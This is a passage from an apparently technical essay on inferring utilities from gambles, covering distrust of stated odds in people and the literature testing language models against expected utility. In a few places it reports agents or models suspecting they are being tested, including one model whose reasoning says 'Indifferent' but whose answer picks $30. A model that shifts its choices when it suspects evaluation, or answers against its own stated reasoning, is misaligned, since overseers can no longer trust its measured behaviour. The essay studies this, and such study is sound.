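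A tester might instead reward particular outcomes, such as the ones that sound most generous. The observer then recovers (1 − e)u(x) + eV(x), which again depends only on the prize. As with doubt about whether a prize will arrive, the agent satisfies every axiom, so the observer has no sign that anything is wrong.

### Suspicion of the person offering the bet

People in experiments may also have doubts of this kind. In *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (1992), the statistician Joseph Kadane, who co-wrote the exchange-rate example, argues that such doubts could account for the choices that Allais and Ellsberg described. He points out that expected utility theory uses the decision maker's own credences, so neither pattern is a paradox if she gives some probability to strategic behaviour by the person making the offers.

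A small suspicion can be enough to produce Allais's choices. Suppose a million dollars has a utility of 1 for someone and five million has a utility of 1.2. (These numbers are not Kadane's.) If she trusts the odds, the first gamble is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 = 1.01, so she prefers it to a certain million. If she instead has a 2% credence that the other person will find a way to make any gamble lose, the gamble is worth 0.98 × 1.01, or about 0.99, so she takes the certain million. In the second choice both options are gambles, so her suspicion reduces both values by 2%, and she still prefers the 10% chance of five million to the 11% chance of one million.

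In Ellsberg's two-urn example, suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the other person will fill the second urn after hearing which colour she has picked, so that she loses. Her chance of winning with that urn is then 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 on either colour, while her chance with the first urn is still ½.

Kadane wanted to defend expected utility as a standard for rational choice, and the explanation does that as long as the suspicion is reasonable. It doesn't help the observer much, because a rational agent who doubts the stated odds can make choices that don't fit any utilities at those odds.

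The other person might also know more. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, quotes Ramsey's remark that proposing a bet to someone may change his opinion, and studies what happens when both sides have private information. In his main example, two people with different initial credences each see a private clue about an election and then decide whether to bet with each other. Each knows that the other is more likely to accept after seeing a contrary clue. They will not bet at any odds unless their initial odds differ by more than a factor of four. Two people who start with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore refuse every bet, although without the clues both would have accepted one at even money.

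Better terms can make someone refuse a bet. In another of Morris's examples, a person who has seen a bad clue will pay 70 cents for a ticket that might pay a dollar, refuse it at 60 cents and accept it again at 50. At 60 cents the seller agrees only if she has also seen a bad clue, and the lower price doesn't make up for that. An observer who adjusts the odds until an agent changes its mind assumes that the agent will change its mind only once.

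Morris accepts that hidden information does not fully explain how people choose between Ellsberg's two urns. If someone offers to sell you a bet on red from the second urn, you might well suspect that it contains few red balls. But if she lets you choose among bets on either colour from either urn, you learn nothing about the second urn from her offer, and many people still avoid that urn. Morris suggests that they are following a rule of thumb that usually works, since someone who asks for odds at which you would bet either way is often about to exploit you. Even with a free choice, you might suspect that she could still change the urn's contents, but an experimenter can deal with that by sealing the urn first.

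He also suggests a way to tell hidden information from a real dislike of unknown odds. Something the other side knows might explain each of a person's choices, but if the other side would have to know something different for every choice, a dislike of unknown odds is the better explanation.

### How people treat stated odds

In 1989 the economist Kip Viscusi proposed that people treat the probabilities stated in an experiment as imperfect information and combine them with what they already expected. His *prospective reference theory* reduces to ordinary expected utility when people trust the stated probabilities completely.

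The theory needs some account of what people would have expected. Jaspersen and Ragin (2022), in *A Model of Anchoring and Adjustment for Decision-Making under Risk*, use equal chances, although they explain the result by mental shortcuts instead of distrust. Their example is a gamble with a 70% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of $10, which is worth $38 on average. A person who finds the calculation hard starts from the plain average of the two prizes, $30. She sees that the better prize is more likely and adjusts upwards, but not far enough, perhaps to $35. For a lottery with n outcomes, an outcome with a stated probability of p then gets a weight of

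γp + (1 − γ)/n

where γ measures how far she adjusts. This is the formula for partial trust with w = γ and r = 1/n. A certain prize is a lottery with a single outcome, so it gets a weight of 1.

This formula can lead someone to prefer a worse gamble. If γ = 0.8, someone who values money in proportion to its amount values a 50% chance of $100 at $50. A worse gamble gives her a 25% chance of $100, a 25% chance of $99 and a 50% chance of nothing. Each of these three outcomes gets a third of the remaining 0.2 of the weight, so the two good ones each get 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2/3, or about 0.27. She values this gamble at about $53, so she prefers it even though it can never pay more than the first one and may pay less.

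People do make mistakes like this. Jaspersen, König-Kersting and Ragin (2026), in *Prospective reference theory*, designed an experiment to test for the pattern of mistakes that Viscusi's theory predicts. His theory fitted the subjects' inferior choices better than rival models did. Subjects who were more prone to anchoring (staying too close to an initial number) also tended to respond less to changes in probability, so some of them may have been using a shortcut rather than doubting the experimenter.

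Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, looked for the cause by asking people how sure they were of their own answers. In their main experiment on gambles, 500 people named the certain sum they valued as much as a stated chance, from 1% to 99%, of winning a prize between $15 and $25. Each person then said how certain they were that their true valuation was within 50 cents of that sum. They reported some uncertainty about 83% of their answers.

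The less sure people were, the less their answers varied with the odds. For people who reported no uncertainty, each additional percentage point of probability raised the sum they would pay for a chance at the prize by 0.73% of the prize on average, and the median answer showed almost no distortion of the odds. For people who were 50% uncertain, the increase was about 0.4% of the prize. On Enke and Graeber's fitted line, these people would pay about 33% of the prize for a 1% chance of winning it and about 71% for a 99% chance.

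Enke and Graeber describe the average answer as

λ × (best answer) + (1 − λ) × (default answer)

where the best answer is the one that maximises the person's expected utility, and λ falls as the problem gets harder. They estimated a default of about 0.4 of the prize for gambles, and about 0.5 when people had to judge probabilities. A column by Enke and Graeber, also called *Cognitive uncertainty*, has a well-known example of such a default. In 2011, Barack Obama heard from intelligence officers that the chance of finding Osama bin Laden in a certain Pakistani compound was somewhere between 30% and 95%. He replied that it was 50:50.

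To test whether difficulty was the cause, the researchers made the same gambles harder to evaluate. Some people saw a probability of 10% written as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. In an earlier experiment with 700 people, the computer drew the probability at random from a narrow range around the original figure, which leaves expected utility unchanged. Both changes made people less sure of their answers and less responsive to the odds. Writing 10% as an arithmetic problem gives people no new reason to distrust the experimenter, so distrust can't be the whole explanation.

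The difference between doubt and difficulty matters for the standard gamble because doubt spreads the recorded utilities out, while difficulty may squeeze them together. If an agent partly distrusts the stated probability, the observer records 0.75 for Paris instead of 0.7. For difficulty, Enke and Graeber's formula pulls the answer towards the middle, and in a standard gamble the answer is itself a probability. If their formula carries over to that task, with λ = 0.8 and a default of 0.5, someone whose best answer is 0.7 will say 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

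Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, locate the distortion in how people perceive the probability itself. In their model, the brain stores a probability as a noisy signal and then makes a best guess about what it was, using its expectations about which probabilities are common. They fitted the model to three existing sets of data:

- 86 people judging what percentage of the dots in a picture were a certain colour
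- 75 people choosing between gambles and certain sums, which gave a price for each gamble
- 153 people making a total of 187,150 choices between gambles

In all three, the signal was most precise near 0 and 1. The distortion was similar in the task with dots, where subjects had no stated odds to distrust. Such a pattern in someone's choices is therefore weak evidence that they doubt the stated odds.

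Tong and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 26 people, in which the percentage of coloured dots was usually close to one of two values. People's estimates moved towards those two values, so their expectations had adapted to what they had seen. If the same is true of stated odds, r depends on the chances the agent has been offered. An observer who mostly offered high chances might raise r from 0.5 to 0.8, and with w = 0.8 she would then record 0.675 for Paris instead of 0.75.

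### How an observer can check for doubt

Each kind of doubt gives the observer something to vary. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with a true utility of 0.7 for Paris.

| Check | An agent without doubts | An agent with doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the matching chances of three events that cover every possibility | They add up to 1 | They add up to 0.875 if it partly distrusts the number |
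| Compare raising a chance of Rome from 98% to 99% with raising it from 99% to certainty | Both are worth the same | The second is worth 13.5 times as much if it partly distrusts the number |
| Measure Paris again with a random device that the agent trusts more (w = 0.95) | Paris stays at 0.7 | Paris falls from 0.75 to 0.71 if it partly distrusts the number |
| Measure Paris again after making Rome more believable (c = 0.95) | Paris stays at 0.7 | Paris falls from 0.875 to 0.74 if it doubted that Rome would arrive |
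| Change what a tester would seem to reward, from caution to boldness | Paris stays at 0.7 | Paris falls from 0.95 to 0.45 if it gives a 20% chance to being tested |

A sum below 1 can come from ambiguity aversion as well as from distrust of the wheel. For example, someone might have a matching chance of 0.4 for each colour in Ellsberg's second urn. Testing two events as well as three helps to distinguish the two explanations. With two events, an agent that falls back on even odds will have a sum of 1, while the ambiguity-averse bettor's sum is 0.8. If the agent falls back on 0.4 instead, as Enke and Graeber's estimate for gambles would suggest, the sum is 1.05 with two events and 0.95 with three.

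Comparing certain prizes with nearly certain ones can reveal partial distrust, because such distrust creates a jump at certainty. With w = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the agent treats 98% as 0.884 and 99% as 0.892, but treats a certain prize as certain. Someone who simply likes certainty, or who thinks any gamble gives the other person a chance to cheat, would show the same jump. Changing the random device can help separate these explanations. Letting a bettor inspect the wheel and choose the winning slots should reassure her if she suspects cheating, but it gives her no reason to change her mind if she simply likes certainty.

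In a prompt, a researcher changes the device by changing its description, for example by replacing "a 70% chance" with a draw from an urn that contains 70 winning balls out of 100. The new wording should be about as easy to follow as the old one, or a change in the results might reflect difficulty. The researcher can also check for difficulty by measuring in both directions, first finding the certain sum that matches a 70% chance of $100, then finding the chance of $100 that matches that sum. An agent that merely distrusts the odds will come back to 70%, since the same discount applies both times. An agent whose answers drift towards the middle will arrive at a different chance. If it values money in proportion to its amount and follows Enke and Graeber's formula with λ = 0.8 and a default of one half, it will name $66 the first time and about 63% the second.

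Making a prize more believable is the only check in the table that can detect doubts about whether it will arrive, but it is hard to do without also changing how desirable the prize is. The observer could say that the hotel in Rome has already confirmed the booking, which should raise the agent's credence without making the trip more desirable. If she added that the hotel overlooks the Forum, the trip would become both more vivid and more desirable, and she could not tell which had changed the result. If she has a long list of outcomes, she can also check whether utilities cluster near 0 for the least plausible ones, good and bad alike. That would suggest that she is measuring belief as well as desire.

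Asking the agent how far it believes the stated odds, then using its answer in place of p, would be quicker but may be inaccurate, because the probabilities people report may not be the ones they act on. Viscusi and Evans (2006), in *Behavioral Probabilities*, estimated people's utilities together with the probabilities that guided their decisions. These differed from the probabilities people reported after receiving information about a risk, because the information had too much influence on what they did. Allowing for the difference changed what the estimated utilities implied.

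## Do language models value stated lotteries as expected utility requires?

Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of 23 language models and tested whether the models valued gambles by expected utility. Utilities derived from gambles would fit the formula by construction, so the researchers derived utilities from how often a model changed its answer to the same question.

### Utilities from inconsistent answers

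Eighteen of the 23 models were open, meaning anyone can download them. The other five were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Each model chose between pairs of the 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers first estimated the utilities from a random selection, then concentrated on pairs that seemed close in value. They usually asked each question ten times.

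Their formula for the probability that a model picks one outcome over another comes from the *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that an agent comparing two outcomes draws a value for each from that outcome's own bell curve and picks the outcome with the higher value. The mean of an outcome's curve counts as its utility, and the variance reflects how noisy its value is.

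Suppose the variances of any two outcomes add up to 1. If a model picks Paris over staying at home 84% of the time, Paris is 1 unit better than home. If it picks Rome over Paris 69% of the time, Rome is half a unit better than Paris. Rome is then 1.5 units better than home, so the model should pick Rome over home about 93% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit more accurately for larger models.

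Some models gave the same letter regardless of the order of the options, mostly when they had no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders counts such answers as an even split between the options, and it helped the fitted utilities predict other choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference.

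*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. So these models also rank outcomes consistently, but an agent can rank outcomes consistently and still misjudge gambles.

### Do the two scales agree?

In a standard gamble, the chances define the utility scale. Paris has a utility of 0.7 because the agent is indifferent between Paris and a 0.7 chance of Rome, so the expected utility formula holds for that gamble by definition. The Thurstonian model instead uses the noise in the answers to define the scale, so gambles give a second measurement of the same utilities. The lottery test checks whether the two scales agree. In the example above, home is at 0, Paris at 1 and Rome at 1.5. A two-thirds chance of Rome (otherwise home) has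 an expected utility of ⅔ × 1.5 = 1, so if the scales agree, the model will choose it over Paris half the time.

Mazeika and colleagues included gambles, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", among the options they gave models, and estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices. They then compared that utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the gamble's outcomes. The average gap was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

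They found the same trend for *implicit lotteries*, which are uncertain outcomes described without probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. The gap between a lottery's utility and this kind of average had a correlation of −0.68 with the MMLU score. They take this as a sign that models do more than plug stated numbers into a formula.

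Both results are encouraging, but some of these tests are easy to pass. At even odds, a model that ignored the stated 50% and gave each outcome equal weight would do just as well as one that used it. In an implicit lottery, the outcomes may have similar utilities. If these are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, any probabilities will give an average between 1.0 and 1.2, so a small gap is weak evidence of which probabilities the model used. The trend could also come partly from noise. Less capable models answer less consistently, which makes both sides of the comparison less accurate, so the gap might shrink with capability even if every model handled odds equally well.

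A large gap would be hard to interpret too. GPT-4o's fitted utilities for quantities of well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of the quantity, so going from 1 year of healthy life to 10 added about as much as going from 10 to 100. If this is its utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, GPT-4o should be indifferent between 10 years for certain and an even chance of 1 year or 100, although the gamble yields 50.5 years on average. But the model could also produce this curve if it valued every year equally and found 1 and 10 easier to tell apart than 91 and 100. It would then take the gamble and fail the lottery test, even though its preferences satisfied all the axioms with a utility function linear in years. The Thurstonian model could account for some of this effect by giving larger quantities a larger variance.

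### Testing the axioms

Researchers can also check the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem one at a time, without estimating any utilities. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this with several families of models:

| Condition | What the model had to do | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer a question twice, with the options swapped | Refusing to compare the options, or changing its choice |
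| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs | A cycle |
| Continuity | Choose between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points | Switching more than once |
| Independence | Compare two options, then compare them again with the same third option mixed into both | Reversing its preference |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met the conditions more often than models that answered at once. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that answer at once often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

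The tests of continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a model could pass them by following it, whatever its own preferences. The sample question on independence lacks the trade-off between certainty and a larger prize that leads people to make Allais's choices. One option gives a 67% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, and the other gives a 67% chance of $20 and otherwise $10, so the first is clearly better.

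In a further experiment that set no such goal, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, chose between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a stated 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the certain sum. The model switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum. The researchers' fits to its choices suggest that it weighted the outcomes almost exactly by the stated chances and valued money in proportion to its amount.

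This is good evidence against one kind of doubt about the stated odds. Suppose an agent values money in this way but only partly trusts the odds, treating 30% as 34% and 70% as 66%. It would not switch where the average payoffs are equal. Offered $100 for certain or a 30% chance of $317, it would value the gamble at about $108 and take it, although the average payoff is $95. It would also turn down a 70% chance of $150, valuing it at $99 when the average payoff is $105.

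The model behaved very differently when the prompt told it to act afraid. It almost never gambled, and the fitted weights were low even for high stated probabilities. We can't tell from these choices whether the character distrusted the stated odds or disliked risk, because either could make it refuse nearly every gamble.

Tak and colleagues also reproduce a model's reasoning about whether it prefers $20 or $30. The reasoning switches between choosing the larger sum and being indifferent, since an AI can't receive money, and includes speculation about whether the user is testing the model. It ends with "Indifferent", but the model then answers with the letter for $30. Without the reasoning, that answer would have looked like an ordinary preference for more money.

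Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied what models choose without any reasoning. Twelve models picked between investments by producing a single letter. The prompts gave each investment's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) instead of the odds of particular results. The researchers assumed that a model values an investment at

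V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percentage points. This is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the actual return. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk.

All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. That range is wide enough to affect which investments they should choose. Between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20%, a model should take the riskier investment if its β is below about 0.009 and the safer one if it is above. Even the least risk-averse of the twelve differed from Qwen3-4B, which showed almost no risk aversion when it reasoned about gambles on money. The experiments differed in how they described the options and in whether the models could reason, so either could be responsible.

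Every model preferred investments with a higher return and less risk, and at least 86% of each model's tested triples were consistent. The models did much worse when the two options were identical. Several picked the same letter almost every time, as Mazeika and colleagues had also found for options close in value. The standard gamble measures utility by finding the point at which a model has no preference, so if a researcher shows the options in only one order, the result will depend partly on which came first.

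Adding a clearly inferior third investment also changed the relative odds of picking the original two, which violates what economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. This condition is different from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries, so the result doesn't count against expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

Buchanan and Foster's work also helps explain where the noise in a model's choices comes from. The probability of each possible answer depends on an internal score that the model gives it, called a *logit*. With two answers A and B at the usual settings,

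P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

In Gemma 4 31B, a one-unit advantage in V adds 1.48 to the gap between the scores, so the model picks the better investment about 81% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same advantage adds only 0.04, and the model picks the better investment about 51% of the time. The two models may rank the investments the same way and still have very different utilities when utility is measured relative to noise.

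### Prospect theory and the effect of reasoning

*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from expected utility. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. They also replace each probability p with a weight w(p). Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, use a common formula for this:

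w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ = 1, the weight is the probability itself. If γ = 0.7, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 17% and a 90% chance a weight of about 78%. Fitting γ can therefore show whether a model weights outcomes by their stated probabilities.

Results can vary between experiments, even for the same model. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, gave a compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B 56 choices between gambles and certain sums, 100 times each. For gains, they found a γ of 1.00 and a utility proportional to x^1.06, where x is the amount of money. Wang and colleagues gave the ordinary version of the model 35 choices between pairs of gambles, 256 times each, and found a γ of 0.87 and a utility proportional to x^0.60. An even chance of $100 is worth about $52 to the model on the first set of figures and about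 $31 on the second. The gambles, prompts and fitting methods all differed, so neither result is a reliable estimate of how the model values money in general.

By Wang and colleagues' criteria, prospect theory failed to describe two of the seven models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They switched off reasoning in the open models and told the others not to calculate expected values, so their results describe quick answers.

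Reasoning models come much closer than conversational models or people to maximising the average payoff. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. They then correlated the choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for their conversational counterparts, such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. The figure for people may be low because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected utility.

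Changing the order of the options or switching from gains to losses strongly affected conversational models but had little effect on reasoning models. Comparing the conversational and reasoning versions of several open models suggests that training in mathematical reasoning causes most of this difference.

The fitted parameters from this experiment need to be interpreted with caution. With stated odds, GPT-5.1 had a γ of 0.81, which would normally mean that it distorted probabilities, but its choices closely matched those of an agent that doesn't distort them. Because the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, quite different parameters can predict the same choices. When fitted to people's choices, one version of the theory gave utilities proportional to x^0.87 and another gave x^0.04, and the two fitted about equally well. Ge and colleagues advise readers to rely on the broad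 contrast between the two groups of models.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested more recent models. The models chose between a certain amount and a gamble with an even chance of two other amounts, with gains and losses of up to £12. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Llama 4 Maverick took it 32% and 23% of the time in those two cases. When the average payoffs were equal, most models preferred the certain amount. They showed little loss aversion, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with a classic estimate of 2.25 for people.

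The models also rated how good or bad each amount would feel, and these ratings can be compared with their choices. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 the top rating on average, while its ratings for gains of £2 or less averaged 76% of that. If it had chosen by these ratings, with a rating of 0 for winning nothing, it would typically have preferred £2 for certain to an even chance of £12. Its actual choices followed the average payoffs much more closely. When two other models rated several amounts together instead of one at a time, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. How much an extra pound seems to matter to a model can therefore depend on how a researcher asks.

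The models in these experiments are older than the best available in December 2026. Newer reasoning models probably do at least as well on simple gambles over money, since their predecessors already come close to the highest average payoff. It is less clear how they would value gambles over outcomes without a price.

### Odds in words and in records

Prompts can state odds in words instead of numbers. Wang and colleagues also measured how each model interpreted 14 expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful". They offered the model a choice between a numerical chance of a prize and, for example, a "likely" chance of the same prize, and varied the number until the model chose each option half the time. That number is the expression's matching chance.

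If an expected utility maximiser values a "likely" chance the same as a 75% chance, it should make the same choices with either. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the numerical chances in their original gambles with the expressions that matched them most closely for each model. Most models' attitudes to risk stayed fairly stable, but λ and γ often changed considerably, especially in smaller models. Some of the change may come from the method, because the researchers had to rescale the expressions' values so that the chances in each gamble added up to 100%. Still, for some models, the chance that matched an expression in one kind of choice did not reliably predict how they would treat that expression in another.

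Models understand verbal expressions of probability reasonably well. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on 11 such expressions. On average, the models ranked them in the same order as people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, closer to 100% than the 85% for people. Most models were also consistent when they converted a number to a word and later back to a number, but a few did no better than chance.

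In half of their conditions, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a record of 20 or 100 past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of $0. This moved the choices of all the leading models further from the highest average payoff, modestly further for most of the reasoning models and much further for the conversational ones. People's choices moved slightly closer to it.

A careful agent might well treat a record of results differently from a stated chance, because it has to estimate the chance itself. Gambles with a 70% and an 80% chance of winning can both easily pay out 15 times in 20. Many models came closer to the highest average payoff with 100 results than with 20, which suggests that the length of the prompt was not the problem. A researcher who uses records instead of stated odds gives up control over the probability, and the utilities she infers will depend on an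 estimate she can't see.

### What a model shows by passing

If a model's choices change with the stated odds as expected utility requires, the odds must be affecting how it values the gambles. The best reasoning models choose this way in simple gambles over money, so their choices are unlikely to reflect a general tendency to ignore or shrink the numbers in a prompt.

But a model can use a stated probability without believing it, and in gambles over money it may only be multiplying the odds and payoffs given in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues' lottery test is more informative when the outcomes have no price, because the model must then combine the odds with its own valuation. Even then, it may be accepting the odds only for the sake of the question, and it may doubt that some of the outcomes could ever happen. If it discounts each outcome by a fixed amount wherever that outcome appears,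 both scales will include the discount and still agree.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) also points out that a model that satisfies all the axioms of subjective expected utility behaves as if it had some set of credences and some utility function, but "both could be terrible". To test whether a model adopts stated probabilities as its credences, a researcher could offer it the same prize on either of two events, one it finds plausible and one it considers almost impossible, and state that each has a 70% chance. A model that takes both numbers at face value will be indifferent between the two bets, provided it doesn't care about the events themselves.

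## Do a model's own beliefs show through the stated probabilities?

Capable models seem to have credences of their own, at least in the sense that attributing credences to them helps to predict what they do. Smolin and Wilder predicted the most capable models' answers from a single inferred credence per case, and the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. When such a model reads odds it finds implausible, its choice could follow the odds, its own credence or something in between.

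### When hard work hurts your chances

Mazeika and colleagues built 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. Fixed probabilities connect the states. One starting state might lead to the good final state 70% of the time, for example, and the other only 20% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether models value the starting states for where they lead. So they looked for rewards for the final states that would also explain the utilities of the starting states:

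value of a starting state = P(good) × reward for good + P(bad) × reward for bad

The remaining error is called the *instrumentality loss*. Suppose the starting states are working hard and slacking off, and a model assigns a utility of 1 to getting promoted and 0 to missing the promotion. If hard work gives a 70% chance of promotion and slacking off gives 20%, utilities of 0.7 for hard work and 0.2 for slacking off leave no error. The loss fell substantially as models became more capable.

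Mazeika and colleagues then used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones where working hard lowered the chance of promotion, and the loss was much higher. If we swap the two chances in the invented example, the formula gives hard work a value of 0.2 and slacking off a value of 0.7. A model that still values hard work at 0.7 and slacking off at 0.2 can fit the formula only if it would rather miss the promotion than get it, but its utilities for the final states are higher for getting the promotion.

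The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the prompts included the probabilities or whether the researchers used them only to calculate the fit. If the models never saw the probabilities, the result shows that models expect hard work to pay off, but not that they rejected the odds.

If the models did read the odds, they may have kept their own credences anyway. Or they may have accepted the odds and valued the starting states for themselves. Both agents in this table give hard work a utility of 0.7 and slacking off a utility of 0.2, after reading that the chances of promotion are 20% and 70%:

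| | Credence in promotion after hard work | Credence in promotion after slacking off | Value of hard work in itself | Value of slacking off in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the stated odds | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts the stated odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

As in the bet on Rome, each row has a different mix of belief and desire. An experimenter could tell the two agents apart by explaining the strange odds, perhaps by saying that the manager feels threatened by ambitious staff. The explanation should change the credences of an agent that doubted the odds, but it gives an agent that simply likes hard work no reason to like it less.

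The strange text may also have confused the models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models were almost perfect on well-known probability problems in their standard form, but did significantly worse when the same problems were set in a different story. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was nearly exact when the prompt set out the numbers plainly. But in a pilot with only four problems that put the numbers into prose, its answers were off by about 30 percentage points on average, and those of GPT-4o mini, which Mazeika and colleagues had also tested, by about 11. So models of that generation could mishandle stated odds even when the odds didn't conflict with their beliefs.

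But confusion should fade as models improve, and Mazeika and colleagues report that the loss stayed high with the unrealistic odds. It seems more likely that "working hard" is already an implicit lottery, whose utility includes the results the model expects from hard work. Repeating the test with neutral starting states, such as a left-hand and a right-hand corridor, would show whether a model can use the same odds when they don't conflict with its own beliefs.

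### Known and invented quantities

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just considered, even an arbitrary one. Psychologists call this *anchoring* and measure it with an anchoring index, which is the change in the estimates divided by the change in the anchor. If people estimate 130 after considering the number 100, and 179 after considering 200, the index is 49/100, or 0.49, which is roughly the typical figure for people.

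Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured the anchoring index for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For general-knowledge quantities, the median index was 0.000, so the anchor made no difference. For invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Assigning the model a personality or telling it that the study was about anchoring hardly changed either result.

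The model appears to ignore the anchor when it can answer without it, and to rely on it entirely when it has no other information. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be rational for an invented quantity, because the prompt contains no other information about it. Even then, the model sometimes relied on its own prior expectations, and in 3% to 4% of these cases it rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

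Bose did not test quantities that the model partly knew, which would be the most useful comparison for stated probabilities, because a model with a credence of 0.4 in Maria Rivera's victory is neither certain nor ignorant. When people estimate quantities they partly know, anchors still shift their answers substantially.

However, an anchor is only analogous to a stated chance. Nobody claims the anchor is correct, so a model that knows the answer should ignore it. An experimenter who writes "a 70% chance" either claims the figure is right or makes it part of an imaginary gamble, which has no other odds for the model to know. An index of zero on known facts therefore doesn't imply that the model would replace a stated 70% with its own figure.

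Jhang came closer to testing testimony by giving the numbers a source. The prompt presented the same number, too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly in a preliminary round that Jhang dropped the planned tests for them. A model that already has the right answer can reasonably ignore a wrong figure from any source, so the experiment provides little evidence about how these two models treat testimony. By contrast, Qwen3-8B gave nearly full weight even to numbers presented as random, with an index of about 0.95, compared with about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B.

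### Stated odds against priors and evidence

Jhang also gave models probabilities that they had to use. In newly written scenarios, the prompt stated how common a condition was (1%, 10% or 30%) and how accurate a test for it was, then asked for the chance that someone who tested positive had the condition. If the test detects 90% of people with the condition and wrongly flags 10% of people without it, the correct answers are about 8%, 50% and 79%.

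All the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, came close to the correct answers when they gave a single estimate. Partial distrust of the stated odds would have been easy to see. An agent that gave the stated 1% a weight of 0.8 and even odds a weight of 0.2 would treat the 1% as 10.8%, and would answer 52% instead of 8%. So these models used the stated odds in full. But they had little reason to disagree with the numbers, because the scenarios were new, and a model can do the calculation without believing the numbers.

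Coins are a better test of disagreement, because models have a prior about them. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that small open models gave to "heads" as the next word after phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. They then added a statement such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on models without instruction training, which gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. It had more effect on instruction-trained models, especially when the figure was 0% or 100%, but they still leaned towards heads. Example flips had more effect than the statement, and as few as three helped considerably.

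In the earlier formula for partial trust, the first group gave the stated odds almost no weight and relied instead on a probability of about 0.7. This would make a standard gamble unusable. But next-word probabilities may be a poor measure of what a model would say or choose.

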